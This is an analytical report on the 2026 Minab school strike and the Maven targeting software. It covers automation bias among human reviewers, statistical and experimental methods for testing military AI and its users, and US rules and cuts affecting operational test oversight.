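In the first weeks after the strike, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they described as a common human error in war. A week later, Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made it. He wrote that software could have compared the old and new images or searched the internet for the school, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on its lists. Lawfare observed that a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had encouraged people to suspect Claude, and noted earlier mistaken strikes in Afghanistan. One of these killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, two years before Project Maven began.

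These accounts give good reason to think that AI did not create the false record, but less evidence about whether AI affected how people used that record. Albergotti's view that software would have caught the mistake is plausible, but it assumes that someone had set the software to check for such mistakes, and his sources did not know whether anyone had.

Other commentators attributed the problem to the pace of the process. Defense One (2026) argued that Maven lets staff find and select targets faster than people can validate each step. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argued that AI can amplify failures it did not create. Maven could do this even if nobody trusted it too much, because a force that strikes more targets will act on more wrong records unless it also checks more records.

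By September, officials involved in the unreleased inquiry had listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg investigation that cited them. The title overstates AI's role, since AI was only one of the four causes. Some staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag inconsistent intelligence. Palantir reportedly replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data.

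Palantir's reply is fair about the false record, because the Defense Intelligence Agency runs MIDB. But a company whose software depends on someone else's data can still mislead users about how much the software checks that data. Judging Palantir's part would require knowing how its staff and manuals described Maven's checks to users.

Maven may also have had a more direct role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision. Both claims could be true, and both fit the account of an old target list, because Maven could have recommended a site that had been on the list for years. The recommendation would then have repeated the database's mistake, and a commander who treated it as independent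 confirmation would have made a commission error.

The government's descriptions of Maven do not rule this out. A former senior defence official said that intelligence agencies build target databases on Maven itself, according to a Guardian article reposted by Reader Supported News as *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Officials told The New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. The Decoder, however, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Logs of what the software displayed for the Minab site would show which description applies. House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had identified the school, according to Air Force Times, but no public answer has settled the question.

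### When no flag looks like approval

If staff expected Maven to flag inconsistent intelligence, and checked less carefully themselves because it flagged nothing about the school, they made an omission error. The students in the flight simulator made the same kind of error when their aid failed to announce an event.

The lack of a flag is evidence that a target record is correct only if the software would probably have flagged an error. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 records are wrong. If the software compares each record with recent images and public maps and catches 16 of the errors, four remain among the unflagged targets, and a reviewer can reasonably feel reassured. If it doesn't check the records at all, all 20 remain. In both cases, the reviewer of an unflagged target sees the same screen without a warning.

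An accuracy figure would not correct users in this position, because they would be wrong about what Maven did rather than how often it was right. Maven could detect vehicles almost perfectly and still not test whether a building listed as a naval facility had become a school. The display could also have encouraged the mistake if users assumed that a building without one of Maven's blue no-strike boxes had passed a check.

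CNN reported that the databases did carry warnings, which complicates this explanation. According to The New Arab, the alerts were part of the platform on which staff develop targets. Commanders who bypassed them rejected correct advice from a machine, which looks like the opposite of overreliance. But it is a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the reported motive was speed and nobody has said that the commanders distrusted the alerts.

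The alerts also apparently showed commanders only that records were old, not that one of the buildings was a school. If nearly every Iranian target carried the same alert, no one could use it to decide which target to check first, and people may have become used to dismissing it.

Both errors could still have occurred, perhaps made by different people. An analyst might have relied on Maven to find contradictions while a commander overrode the alerts. The commander might even have felt safer overriding them, believing Maven would catch anything serious. Nothing published so far shows that anyone reasoned this way.

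### Telling the causes apart

Missing data, haste, staff cuts and misplaced trust would all have left the school on the list, but they would have left different traces.

| Possible cause | What would have happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Reviewers looked properly but could not reach anything that showed a school | Logs of the files and images they opened, and of what their accounts could access |
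| Haste | Reviewers had no time to refresh the record, or commanders chose not to wait | Deadlines, target quotas, and a record of who dismissed each alert and why |
| Staff cuts | Nobody remained to do a check that specialists used to do | The specialists' past work on Iranian sites, and who took over their tasks |
| Omission error | Reviewers had time and access but did not look because Maven raised no flag | Training material, early interviews, and logs showing less checking of unflagged sites |

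Missing data explains why reviewers did not see the note from 2019, but not why they missed the website and the labels on online maps, unless they worked on networks that made it hard to search the internet. By the test that Jovchevski and colleagues propose, the reviewers could not have found the note, but they may have been able to find the public information.

The evidence for haste is stronger, because three people described the warnings to CNN and two of them gave haste as the reason the warnings were ignored. A basic check would have taken little time. If looking up a building on public maps takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 people. Not every target was a building, and a map search would not reveal an unlabeled civilian site. But the school was labeled, and the list was being prepared before the war. Commanders could probably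 have had the targets checked this way without delaying the campaign for long.

The staff cuts were to a civilian-protection programme that the Pentagon launched in 2022. The programme's plans included mapping civilians' locations in real time and analysing the risks to them before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), civilian-harm teams, which had helped to plan strikes and maintain no-strike lists, were cut by 90%.

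Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating those lists, and that people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date when he worked there. The centre existed for more than two years without anyone correcting the Minab entry, so the cuts did not cause the original mistake. They may have removed a chance to find it, especially in the weeks before the war, when planners knew which country they were about to attack. To show this, an investigator would need evidence that the staff would have checked the Minab entry in time. Bryant and some of Allam's sources worked in this field, so they know it well but also have a motive to think the work was effective.

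The case for an omission error has the least public evidence, even though investigators reportedly considered overreliance on AI a contributing cause. The word "overreliance" is also ambiguous. Erfan describes Maven as doing work that used to take human analysts hours. If commanders replaced those hours with software, the overreliance was mainly an organisational choice, and the analysts may have had no opportunity to check. If the analysts still had the time but no longer used it, this was complacency. Interviews soon after the strike would help distinguish the two, but people who know that a school was hit may find it easier to say that they trusted a machine than that they ignored a warning or did not look.

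An investigator could get better evidence from the logs by comparing how often staff opened recent images for the first day's fixed targets that Maven had flagged and for those it had not. If staff with the same deadlines opened them much less often for unflagged sites, that would suggest they treated the lack of a flag as clearance. If they rarely opened recent images for either group, haste or a lack of access would be a more likely explanation.

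The evidence so far best supports the explanation that the military kept a false record, failed to pass on a correction, and went ahead despite warnings about the age of its data. Overreliance on AI may have weakened the remaining checks, but nobody has shown publicly who relied on which output. A connected database, a refreshed record or a reviewer who searched for the building could each have saved the school even if everything else had failed, so blame for one failure does not reduce the blame for the others.

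### More AI in the review

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts tell whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

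These changes suggest that Maven had not done such checks before, or had not done them well. Anyone who relied on Maven in February to find contradictions was probably relying on a function it lacked.

Automated checking suits this kind of error because software can compare every site on a target list with recent images and public maps, which people with a deadline may not do. A search for schools near planned targets would probably have found the one in Minab. Refusing to use such a tool because Maven may have contributed to the strike would also put civilians at risk.

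The re-check is independent only if it uses information from outside the MIDB entry. A program that reads the entry, summarises it and finds it consistent has only restated it. The program could show that the entry is wrong if it also compared it with last month's satellite image, the building's label on a public map and earlier analysts' notes. Adding open-source intelligence is therefore the most promising part of the overhaul, although the re-check may still share data with the recommendation it is meant to test.

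The re-check also gives reviewers more reason to trust a target without a flag, and so to stop checking it themselves. If human reviewers had been catching ten of the 20 wrong records in 1,000 described above, the other ten were getting through. If the new software catches 12 and reviewers still catch half of the remaining eight, four get through. If reviewers now look only at flagged sites, eight get through, which is still fewer than before. But if the software catches only eight and reviewers ignore the rest, 12 get through, two more than before the re-check was added. Central Command does not appear to have published how many known errors the software finds, or what reviewers do when it finds none.

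Commanders could bypass Maven's new flags if most of them turned out to be false alarms about harmless discrepancies, such as a misspelt name or a new car park. In February, commanders under pressure reportedly bypassed correct warnings about old data.

Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a building as a school and an analyst removes that building from one day's list, the old entry stays in MIDB until someone changes it there. Another unit could later pull up the same entry without seeing the flag, much as the target developers never saw the note from 2019. Pentagon officials stress that people still decide whether to strike. Some defence officials and outside experts worry that wrong or outdated intelligence could still lead to deadly mistakes.

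## What tests can show about a targeting system and its users

After the Minab strike, Central Command had Maven re-check the intelligence behind each target. Testers could measure how well that works by planting known errors in practice records, then counting how many the software finds and how many of the errors it misses are caught by reviewers. A good test can stop people from relying too much on a system, but a poor one can make them rely on it even more by giving them a new reason for confidence.

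### How a test can correct users' trust

In the summer of 2025 the US Air Force ran DASH 2, the second in a series of experiments in which companies build AI tools for air battle managers. The software had to choose a suitable aircraft and weapon for a given target. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, it produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human crews took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of its options were unusable. A general involved gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a target under cloud.

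Knowing that the software does not account for cloud is more useful to operators than an accuracy figure, because they can then accept its choice of weapon on a clear day and check it on an overcast one.

A single pass mark for accuracy would also be hard to justify. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* examined how reliable an aid must be to help people find and identify vehicles. The required reliability depended on whether the aid tended to miss vehicles or raise false alarms, how far away the vehicles were, and whether people had to spot a vehicle or name its type. These factors had less effect on how much people trusted the aid, so users may not notice when it stops helping them.

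Testing people and software together can also reveal too little trust. The Federation of American Scientists policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes trials of air-combat software run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Expert test pilots could override the software, and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. A test of the software alone would not have shown this. In a simulator, testers can let the software carry on after the pilot intervenes and see whether the pilot was right to do so.

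### How a test can mislead users

GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988), the congressional audit that found Aegis crews could predict the next threat, covered tests of six weapon systems. It found that the operators in four of the tests were not typical of future users, mainly because they were unusually skilled or experienced. People in the trade called them "golden crews". Some crews already knew the test range or received cues that a threat was coming. Some targets were hotter, slower or less camouflaged than real ones would often be. In one test, the weather data came from a telephone call to the target area.

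Conditions like these make the users, as well as the weapon, look better than they would in normal service. A crew that knows a threat is coming will be alert when it appears, but might not be after months of quiet shifts. In a test of a targeting program, hand-picked analysts who suspect that the testers have planted mistakes might catch 80% of its wrong flags. If ordinary analysts later catch 30%, commanders who rely on the test will greatly overestimate how many wrong flags are being caught.

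Tests can also overstate the software's accuracy if the test data closely resemble the training data. A program may do well on images from the same flights as its training images and badly on any others. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) therefore requires a separate set of test data that developers never see, with some examples unlike those in training. This makes the accuracy figure more realistic, but it doesn't change how alert the people in the test are.

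The auditors also found that, in all six cases, the armed services' test agencies reported conclusions that went beyond the evidence or lacked important qualifications. The agencies credited one system with "vast superiority" over its competitors when it had been superior in only two of five mission areas. Some reports did not mention the cues that crews had received. The audit is old and covers only conventional weapons, and it is little evidence of how common these faults are today. Even when testers do find a fault in a system, the finding does not protect anyone if users never hear of it, as happened with Patriot.

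When several programs are tested, the best score usually overstates how good the winner is. Breaking Defense (2026) reported the results of the next experiment, DASH 3, in which software from seven teams drew up battle plans. Evaluators judged 97% of the best software's plans viable, compared with 48% of those by human crews. Luck is unlikely to explain all of this large advantage, but it may explain some. Suppose seven equally good programs each produce viable plans 90% of the time, and each submits 30 plans. On average, the best of them would score about 29 out of 30, or 97%, by luck alone.

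The 97% also measures the quality of the plans, not how well operators spot a bad one. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's account of DASH 3, Henley presents the operators' growing trust as a success. One sceptical lieutenant came to trust the software after finding that some of its plans were "about 80% solutions" that people could build on. Her trust may have been well calibrated, since she still expected to improve the plans. But the account doesn't count the bad plans that operators accepted or the good ones they rejected, so it cannot show whether trust rose by the right amount. The simulation also didn't fully include weather, which staff added by hand, so a high score in DASH 3 is weak evidence that developers had solved the problem with cloud.

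Finally, people can mistake approval for a guarantee. Officials approve a system because they judge its error rate acceptable for a particular purpose. An officer who hears only that the system passed may assume the approval means more than that, as the West Point cadets seem to have done with the "tested" adviser.

### What 300 clean trials prove

A program that correctly classifies all 300 buildings in a test may still make mistakes, because a program with a low error rate will often complete 300 trials without an error.

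If p is the program's error rate, its chance of being right in one trial is 1 − p, and its chance of being right in n independent trials is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Testers can look for the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

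p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. A tester who always used this bound would set it below the true error rate at most about one time in 20.

| Trials without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors still possible in 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1 |

After 300 trials without a mistake, testers cannot rule out a rate of 10 wrong recommendations per 1,000 targets, though the real rate could be much lower or even zero. If the program makes one mistake in the 300 trials, the highest rate they cannot rule out rises to about 16 per 1,000.

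The bound is looser for any part of the test, because each part includes fewer buildings. If 240 of the 300 buildings stood in open desert and 60 in towns, the bound for towns is about 5%, or 50 errors in 1,000. A commander about to fight in a town needs the bound for towns.

The trials must also be independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. In DASH 2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 options in an hour, but for only about 20 problems, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Not all of the options were valid. Even if all had been valid, counting them as 6,000 trials to get a bound of 0.05% would be wrong, because a program that overlooks cloud in one problem can get hundreds of options wrong at once. If each problem counted as one trial, the bound would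 be about 14%.

The Air Force's team also observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) in DASH 3. That is encouraging, but Henley does not report how many outputs the team checked, so readers cannot calculate a bound on the hallucination rate. The rule also assumes that scorers recognise every error they see.

### When the conditions change

The 3/n rule applies only if later targets resemble the tested ones and the program stays the same. New terrain breaks the first condition, as it did when Maven's models moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines. If the new area just has more towns and fewer deserts, testers can recalculate the overall error rate from their separate results for each, but they can't do this for jungle if they never tested there.

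Enemy deception is harder to allow for, because the enemy chooses which cases the program has to classify. The 300 test images might not include an inflatable rocket launcher. If the enemy discovers a decoy design that fools the program, it can use that design widely, and the error rate will jump even though the software hasn't changed. Testers can prepare by asking a team to play the enemy and look for ways to fool the program. The team's success rate won't predict how often decoys will work in a war, but users will learn what kinds of decoy to look for.

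Old data can cause errors even if the program and the terrain have not changed. A program that correctly identifies buildings in last week's images may be wrong about them if its only images are seven years old. The test result should therefore include the age of the data.

A model update changes the program itself. According to the U.S. Air Force, a single adjustment to one algorithm in DASH 2 would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Anyone still relying on the 70% figure would have distrusted the new version too much. An update can also make a program worse, or improve its average performance while making it worse at recognising schools.

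Testers can still use some of their earlier evidence after an update if they run both versions on, say, 10,000 new images and compare the answers. If the old version's error rate was at most 1% on images like these and the two versions disagree on 0.5% of them, the new version's error rate can be at most about 1.5%. People can then inspect the 50 images on which the versions disagree to see which was right. This takes much less work than a new test, but the result holds only for the kinds of places and objects in the images.

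### A test for complacency

A test of whether people stop checking a reliable program has to run long enough for them to get used to it. The following design uses invented numbers and the earlier example of a program that flags buildings as rocket stores.

1. Recruit 120 ordinary analysts and divide them at random into three groups of 40. They agree to take part in a study whose full purpose they will learn only afterwards, since people who know that it is about complacency will check more. Nothing they approve goes to a real unit.
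2. Give each analyst 50 buildings a day for 20 working days, or 1,000 in all. The first group's program is right about 995 of them. The second group's program is right about 900. The third group receives the same folders as the first, as ordinary leads with no AI recommendation.
3. Add competing work, such as messages to answer and reports with deadlines, in equal amounts for everyone. Leave enough time for checking, or the test will measure haste instead.
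4. Plant the same five false rocket stores in every analyst's work, about one every four days. In five other folders, leave a clinic next door unmarked, so that the test covers omission errors too. Change the order between analysts, so that a difficult case does not always come late.
5. Put contrary evidence within reach. Each folder contains a two-minute video that opens with one click, and in the ten planted cases it shows the flour or the clinic's sign. Watching all 50 videos takes 100 minutes a day. Before the study, confirm that other analysts with no time pressure nearly always notice the problem.

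The third group is essential because if its members also miss many of the false rocket stores, the cause may be rare errors or hard-to-read evidence rather than trust in the AI. The second group shows whether the program's higher reliability makes the difference. Kahn and her co-authors cite a review that found more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, as in the 1993 experiments.

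Testers should then report several results, because each could mislead on its own.

| Measure | Reason to report it |
|---|---|
| Share of planted false targets approved | Counts commission errors |
| Share of unmarked clinics missed | Counts omission errors |
| Share of correct flags rejected | Exposes analysts who avoid errors by doubting everything |
| Videos opened, and what analysts remember of them | Separates not looking from looking without taking in |
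| The same figures for the first and last weeks | Shows whether checking declines |
| Analysts' estimates of the program's accuracy | Shows whether they overestimate it |

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, explains why the first and third measures belong together. A reviewer who rejects every recommendation catches every error but is useless. The paper also cites a study in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong. If developers add explanations to a targeting program, testers should therefore check how the explanations affect users' responses to both correct and incorrect recommendations.

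Suppose the first group approves 60% of the planted false targets, the second 30% and the third 25%. The difference between the first and third groups would be strong evidence of overreliance. But if the same rates applied to all of each program's errors, an analyst would approve three false targets in 1,000 with the more reliable program and 30 with the less reliable one, so the more reliable program would still be the better choice.

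Because errors must be rare in this design, each group of 40 analysts would have only 200 chances in total to catch a false target. That gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and the real margin would be wider because some analysts are consistently more careful than others. The study would occupy 120 people for a month, which is ten years of one person's work. That is a lot for a research laboratory, but its cost would be very small compared with the Pentagon's budget request for Maven.

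A cheaper option is to plant mistakes in people's normal work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) outlines a hypothetical military drill in which an AI system makes various errors that operators should find by comparing its conclusions with other data. Such a drill can run for months under real working conditions. But without a comparison group that works unaided, it cannot show how many of the errors the operators would have missed anyway. A military would also need a dependable way to withdraw each planted target before anyone could strike it.

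### What military tests have measured

Published military studies include several parts of this design, but none appears to combine them all. Some tests are classified, so an armed force may have run a test with all of them without publishing it.

One of the closest studies is *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021). At a US Army laboratory, 22 qualified drone operators each flew a 60-minute simulated mission. Their main task was to search for an important person in a crowded civilian area. While they searched, an automated aid reported the positions of enemy armoured vehicles, and they had to confirm or deny each report before it disappeared from the screen. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% for the others. Its errors were false alarms, with no vehicle at the reported position.

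This study had real operators, competing work and evidence they could check. But one error in every ten reports is not rare, an hour is a short test, and nobody worked without the aid. Wilson and colleagues wanted to establish a way to change operators' trust for later research, so they concentrated on questionnaires. The two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups, although operators with the more accurate aid were more inclined to trust it over their own judgment when unsure. The researchers recorded how operators used the aid but did not publish how many false alarms the operators confirmed, which would have been more useful for judging complacency.

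Other studies have tested imperfect aids for ground combat. Chen and Terrence simulated the work of a gunner who also operated robots and used a target-recognition aid that made mistakes. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes an experiment in which twelve soldiers decided under time pressure whether to fire at targets that could be friendly or enemy. Such studies can show how people respond to an unreliable aid, but twelve people are too few to measure how often soldiers miss a rare error.

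The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) includes calibrated trust among the things to test during development. The department's 2024 manual includes users' ability to notice and react to unexpected system behaviour among the things to test in operational trials. A short trial with obvious faults could satisfy either document without showing how users behave after a month of correct output.

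### When operators see the software too late

Even a good test achieves little if it comes too late to change the design. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that late testing is a common cause of military accidents. Armed forces have usually bought software through the waterfall model, a fixed sequence in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it near the end. An engineer who worked on Aegis recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then came for one meeting of a few hours.

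Ding describes three ways late feedback leads to accidents. Operators get confusing controls and displays. Developers do not learn how people will use the system, so they miss some dangers. When operators do report a danger, it is often too expensive to fix.

His example of the first of these is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker off Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The destroyer's new navigation system had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and in backup mode people at different stations could take control of the steering, which confused the crew. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on designing equipment for people. When it surveyed crews after the accident, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

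Ding contrasts this with planning software that the Air Force's Kessel Run unit developed through repeated trials with users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the software struggled with the number of flights. The team made several fixes within 12 hours, using feedback from the people planning the airlift.

The argument is persuasive about the McCain, because federal investigators also found that the design had made the crew's errors more likely. It is weaker as a general rule, because Ding compares three accidents under one method with one success under the other, and does not examine waterfall systems that worked safely or fast-moving projects that failed. The McCain's crew was also tired and poorly trained. Ding cautions that Kessel Run's success comes from a single mission, and that a mistake there would have had milder consequences than in the other cases.

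Getting users' feedback earlier would not necessarily reveal overreliance either. The McCain's sailors knew they disliked the touch screens, but an analyst who has stopped checking a program may be very happy with it. Developers would therefore need to test users with planted errors as well as ask for their opinions.

### Faster updates and older evidence

Supporters of faster procurement point to the dangers of delay. Lord and Patt argue in *Compiling Advantage* that the Pentagon treats most software as a finished product. Their main example is the F-35 fighter. Planning, testing and delivering a new block of its software can take years, and meanwhile pilots have to work around faults that testers have already found. If an analyst reports that a targeting program mistakes bakeries for rocket depots, correcting the error next week is safer than correcting it in three years.

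But the analyst who receives a software correction every week never uses exactly the version that testers tried. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), software routinely takes three to six months to get the security authorisation it needs to run on a military network. Shortening that process would not by itself leave enough time to test users, because the complacency study described above takes 20 working days, not counting analysis of the results.

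Users' experience goes out of date as well. An analyst may have learned over six months to distrust a program in snow. If an update corrects that fault but makes the program worse at recognising wet roofs, the analyst will check the wrong images. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe a similar problem with Tesla cars, whose driver-assistance software changed overnight. They say the updates came with written notes but no training or test, and that drivers could easily ignore the instructions.

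Frequent changes could keep analysts more alert by leading them to expect each version to behave differently. People in the 1993 experiments were also more alert when their automation varied. But this would help only if analysts noticed the changes, and it is a poor reason to give them an unpredictable program.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because developers can work quickly with users without sending every change to a unit in combat. According to *Machine Failing*, Kessel Run's engineers rehearsed their repairs in a separate copy of the system before releasing them. A targeting program could similarly give weekly versions to a group of test users and a stable version to everyone else. It would still release urgent corrections immediately, with a short note on what had changed and which earlier test results no longer applied.

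### Benchmarks for military AI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scores for comparing AI models, or successive versions of one model. With a suitable benchmark, testers could check each update in hours. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the Pentagon lacks standard safety benchmarks, especially for systems with open-ended tasks, and relies too much on trials led by AI vendors. One pilot project with the company Scale AI began in February 2024.

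The memo proposes a shared set of military benchmarks for testing a system before the Pentagon awards a contract and again after troops start using it. The tasks, such as identifying objects in satellite images, would reflect particular regions and missions and would include attempts to deceive the model. The memo does not set an interval for repeating the tests, because experts have not agreed on one.

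Shared tests could also save work. Courtney points out that the US armed services have no joint standard for how much evidence is enough, so one service doesn't have to accept another's results. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force program that predicts engine faults, it would have to evaluate the program from the beginning. Some repetition makes sense because ship turbines and aircraft engines differ, but a common format would at least let the Navy see which conditions the Air Force had already covered.

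Benchmarks share the weaknesses of other tests, including the reliance on a headline figure, and have some of their own. Companies can tune a model to familiar questions without making it better at the real task, so testers need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. A model's score also doesn't measure anything about its users.

For that reason, the memo also recommends benchmarks for people and AI working together, including measures of users' trust. These benchmarks would do better to count the wrong recommendations that users accept and the correct ones they reject than to rely on trust ratings alone, which a vendor could raise with a more attractive display. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* adds that people must know which decisions are theirs to make, even when an AI confidently offers to make them. In targeting, an analyst who notices flour in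 the video might score a point for removing the flag and, if the building is already on the strike list, another for telling the commander.

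## US rules and offices for testing military AI, 2023 to 2026

US policy requires realistic tests and trained operators for weapons that use AI. It is less clear whether these rules cover software that only recommends targets. Since 2025, the Pentagon has pressed its staff to field AI faster and cut back the office that oversees operational tests.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, objects that neither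 the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what level is appropriate. A commander could therefore argue that a 20-second review is enough.

The armed services must test these weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and must look for unexpected behaviour. After the first operational tests, they must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. They must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests. These duties apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon.

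The services must certify that operators have trained on the system and periodically review the training so that operators and commanders understand what the system can and cannot do. The courses that Patriot crews took before 2003, which left out false alarms, would probably not meet this requirement. But an operator can know a system's limits and still stop checking it. In the flight-simulator experiments, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not reduce their errors.

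The directive defines failure broadly, to include human error, decoys and faulty interaction between people and machines. However, its purpose is to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. Suppose software wrongly flags the flour warehouse as a rocket store, and a commander believes it and orders a strike. The missile hits the building the commander chose, but the commander meant to destroy rockets. The definition does not settle whether this engagement was unintended. The directive deals mainly with weapons that do something people did not intend, and much less with software that leads people to choose the wrong target.

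### Software that only recommends targets

The directive covers only weapon systems, and it uses the definition of "weapon system" in the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. The directive's glossary classes a weapon system that points out possible targets or ranks selected ones as semi-autonomous, as long as an operator decides what to attack. Software like Maven could therefore fall into either of the first two rows below.

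| Type of system | Testing and training rules apply | Senior officials must approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends targets but is not part of a weapon system | No | No |
| Recommends targets as part of a weapon system, and an operator selects them | Yes | No |
| Selects and attacks targets by itself | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |

Where approval is required, three senior officials must give it before formal development and again before fielding. They examine the test plans, the training, the displays, and the risk to people and objects other than the target. A large change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Some operator-supervised defensive weapons are exempt, probably including Patriot's automatic mode when used against missiles.

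Software that only recommends targets is exempt from the senior review in either case. One argument for the exemption is that a person still chooses each target and senior officials could not review every program that ranks a list. But the exemption depends on that person being an effective safeguard, and complacency makes them less effective. The gap in the first row is more serious because the directive's testing and training rules don't apply there either, though other Pentagon rules may still require tests.

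The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly how it classifies Maven.

The 2023 text may also be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the order made a relatively obscure document central to an argument over AI and bombing. The 2023 text appears to be the latest version published as of early December, but officials could have replaced it without announcing the change.

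### An independent check on tests

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) leads the Pentagon office that independently oversees operational testing. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed in tests or in combat, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. By law the director reports directly to the Defense Secretary and to Congress, and so can raise problems with a weapon without going through the service that wants to buy it.

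The services carry out most of the tests. DOT&E approves their plans for operational tests of the largest programmes and of others on its oversight list, then evaluates the results. Directive 3000.09 also requires it to oversee test standards for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and to set standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding. The three senior officials decide whether to field an autonomous weapon, and DOT&E has one seat on the working group that advises them.

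The rules described in the previous section, on separate test data and users' reactions to unexpected behaviour, come from DOT&E's 2024 manual on testing AI. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) adds that wider use of AI makes it more important to measure how usable systems are and how much workload, fatigue and frustration they cause. Carroll Quade, then performing the director's duties, writes in the introduction that surveys are "often the only means to evaluate these issues".

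Surveys can show whether a display frustrates people, but they detect complacency poorly. Trust questionnaires revealed little in the earlier studies of Army aviators and drone operators. An analyst who has stopped opening the drone videos might report a light workload and no frustration. DOT&E would have to ask the services to plant errors to find out whether users catch them.

### The cuts of May 2025

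On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) to reduce its workforce and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee tests.

Published staff figures differ because they cover different things. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, or by 76%, according to GAO figures in an August letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The GAO figures include administrative staff but not military personnel. The letter separately gives a cut of about 74% for the reorganisation plan. Press reports in 2025 often gave a smaller fall, from 94 people to about 45. The press figures apparently covered people in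 post, including military staff, whereas an authorised post may be vacant. Hegseth's order allowed for 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, which matches the press figure of about 45.

DOT&E also shortened its oversight list from 265 programmes to 173. GAO attributes this to several factors, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. Each remaining person still has more programmes to oversee. The number of programmes rose from about two to almost six per civilian post, based on GAO's figures, and from 2.8 to 3.8 per person, based on the press figures. The press figures probably better reflect the change in daily work, because GAO's count of civilian posts includes those that were vacant before the cuts and excludes military staff.

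The averages don't show whether the remaining staff know the systems they oversee. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. Someone who specialises in ships or armour might check that a targeting system was tested without noticing that all the test images came from one desert.

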